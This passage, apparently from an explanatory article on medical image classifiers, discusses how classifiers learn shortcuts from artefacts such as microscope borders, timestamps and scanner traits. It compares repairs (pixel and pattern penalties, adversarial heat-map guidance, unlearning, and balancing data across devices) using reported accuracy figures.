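| ISIC2019, 25,331 skin images | Tell eight types of lesion apart | Black microscope border on 20% of melanomas | Rulers, plasters, skin marker, reflections |
| HyperKvasir, 10,662 images of the digestive tract | Detect disease | Timestamp on 10% of diseased images | Insertion tube |
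| CheXpert, 28,878 X-rays | Detect an enlarged heart | Extra brightness in 10% of images with an enlarged heart | Pacemakers |
| PTB-XL, 21,837 heart recordings | Identify heart conditions | Static in 50% of recordings with a thickened left ventricle | None |

They compared several repairs. A pixel penalty adds a term to the loss that grows when the prediction is sensitive to the artefact's pixels:

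total loss = classification loss + λ × Σ (mᵢ × gᵢ)²

Here mᵢ is 1 for pixels in the artefact and 0 elsewhere, gᵢ is the gradient of the logarithm of the prediction at pixel i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A pattern penalty does the same for the artefact's pattern in the classifier's internal values, so it also works for an artefact with no location, such as extra brightness. A third repair subtracts this pattern from the internal values without retraining, either for every image or only when the artefact seems to be present.

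The table shows results for one type of network, ResNet-50. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy on ordinary test images and the second is accuracy after the researchers added the artefact to the test images of every class.

| Planted artefact | Before repair | Pixel penalty | Pattern penalty | Pattern subtracted when present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope border | 87% / 28% | 84% / 51% | 86% / 76% | 87% / 60% |
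| Timestamp | 97% / 62% | 97% / 82% | 97% / 96% | 97% / 92% |
| Brightness | 81% / 44% | – | 82% / 79% | 81% / 76% |

The pattern penalty removed nearly all the damage from the timestamp and the brightness, but the skin classifier still lost ten points when the border was present. Some of that loss may occur because a black border can hide part of a lesion, rather than because the classifier relies on the border. Testing a classifier trained without the border on images that have it would show how much of the loss comes from hidden lesions, but Pahde and colleagues do not report that result.

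Subtracting the pattern from every image can lower accuracy when the pattern overlaps with features the classifier needs. With another type of network, VGG-16, this overlap caused accuracy on ordinary skin images to fall from 85% to 42%.

The pixel penalty doesn't always need hand-drawn outlines. On the VGG-16 skin classifier, outlines the software generated raised accuracy with the border present from 25% to 73%, the same as exact outlines did.

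### When the map and the accuracy disagree

The same experiments show that a repair has to be judged by the repaired classifier's predictions, because the heat map can lead a developer to reject a repair that helped. On the heart recordings, the penalty lowered the rate of false alarms caused by the static from 43% to 32%, but the share of the heat map that fell on the static rose from 48% to 57%.

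Mistaking a failed repair for a successful one is more dangerous than the reverse. Pahde and colleagues also applied the pattern penalty to vision transformers. A measure of the networks' sensitivity to the artefact's internal pattern fell to zero for all three kinds of image, but accuracy on images with the artefact hardly changed. It rose from 27% to 31% for the microscope border and from 25% to 31% for brightness, and stayed at 42% for the timestamp. The networks had presumably kept using the artefact through some other internal pattern.

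Pahde and colleagues judge their repairs mainly by accuracy, which is stronger evidence than improved heat maps would be. However, the test images come from the same collections as the training images, and the before-and-after figures cover only planted artefacts. The researchers show that the software can find and outline real rulers and pacemakers, but not that correcting for these artefacts makes the classifiers diagnose better.

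### Keeping attention inside the lungs

Reveal2Revise penalises a classifier for relying on a known artefact. A broader approach is to penalise reliance on anything outside the anatomy, so that nobody has to identify the artefact first. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, train a classifier this way on a public collection of 21,165 chest X-rays with lung outlines.

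Their heat maps come from class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these heat maps from the lung outlines. The classifier then learns to predict the right diagnosis and, at the same time, to produce heat maps that the discriminator misclassifies as lung outlines. Hospitals can use the finished classifier without the outlines or the discriminator.

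The paper reports better focus on the lungs and more robust predictions. One of its main measures is the share of the heat map outside the lungs, which the training directly reduces. This measure would improve even if training had changed only the heat maps and not what the classifier relies on. As with Grad-CAM, a cell over the lung can also respond to pixels outside the lung, so information about lettering could still reach the prediction through those cells.

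The maps also leave out negative values, so lettering that lowers the score for the correct diagnosis doesn't appear on them, and the discriminator can't penalise it. Scanner noise inside the lungs is in the same region that the training encourages the classifier to use.

The paper also measures how often rotating an image flips the prediction, which tests the predictions but not their dependence on the scanner. The introduction proposes changing the area around the lungs and checking whether the prediction stays the same. This edit test would be better evidence than the share of the map inside an outline.

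In *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used an older approach that doesn't need heat maps. They trained an extra network to recognise an artefact from a melanoma classifier's internal values, and trained the classifier to make that network fail. They reported less bias from surgical ink and rulers, and better results on new data after the classifier had unlearned which instrument took the picture. Unlike a penalty on attention outside the anatomy, this method can work on a trace that covers the whole image, but the training images must be labelled with the artefact or instrument. If most of the melanomas were photographed with one instrument, a classifier trained to discard information about the instrument may also lose some signs of melanoma.

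### Balancing the devices

Collecting balanced data removes the benefit of learning the shortcut. If every device scans the same proportion of patients with the disease, recognising the device doesn't help to predict the diagnosis. This works for lettering, noise, stain and sharpening, and for traces that nobody has noticed. It requires only a record of which device took each image. Balancing worked for the photoacoustic classifiers that Bender and colleagues trained.

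Using many devices is not enough, because the proportions have to match. In the first section's example, clinic A supplied 600 diseased and 400 healthy eyes, and clinic B supplied 100 and 900. A developer could match the proportions by discarding images:

| Target in both clinics | Diseased images kept | Healthy images kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% diseased | 144 of 700 | 1,300 of 1,300 | 1,444 |
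| 60% diseased | 700 of 700 | 467 of 1,300 | 1,167 |

The first option discards most of the diseased eyes, and the second most of the healthy ones. Achara and colleagues warn that a smaller training set can make a classifier worse, and suggest using OSCAR to check whether an imbalance does any harm before discarding images to correct it. But OSCAR needs a balanced classifier for its comparison, and a developer who has trained one and finds that it diagnoses well could use it in place of the audited classifier.

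Weighting keeps all 2,000 images. To make both clinics 35% diseased, each diseased eye from clinic B would count 3.5 times in the loss and each healthy one 0.72 times. The 100 diseased eyes from clinic B, and any oddities they share by chance, would then have a large influence on the classifier. Cajas and colleagues cite evidence that oversampling, which repeats images from small groups, may not reduce disparities and can even worsen them.

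A hospital with two cameras could avoid these compromises by planning the collection so that patients are assigned to a camera at random, before anyone knows the diagnosis, and both cameras stay in use throughout the study. Randomising the camera doesn't help with differences that arise after assignment, such as an operator taking more care or using a brighter flash when an eye looks diseased. The overexposed spot could then still predict disease within each camera's images. To check, the developer would have to compare how often the spot appears in diseased and healthy eyes.
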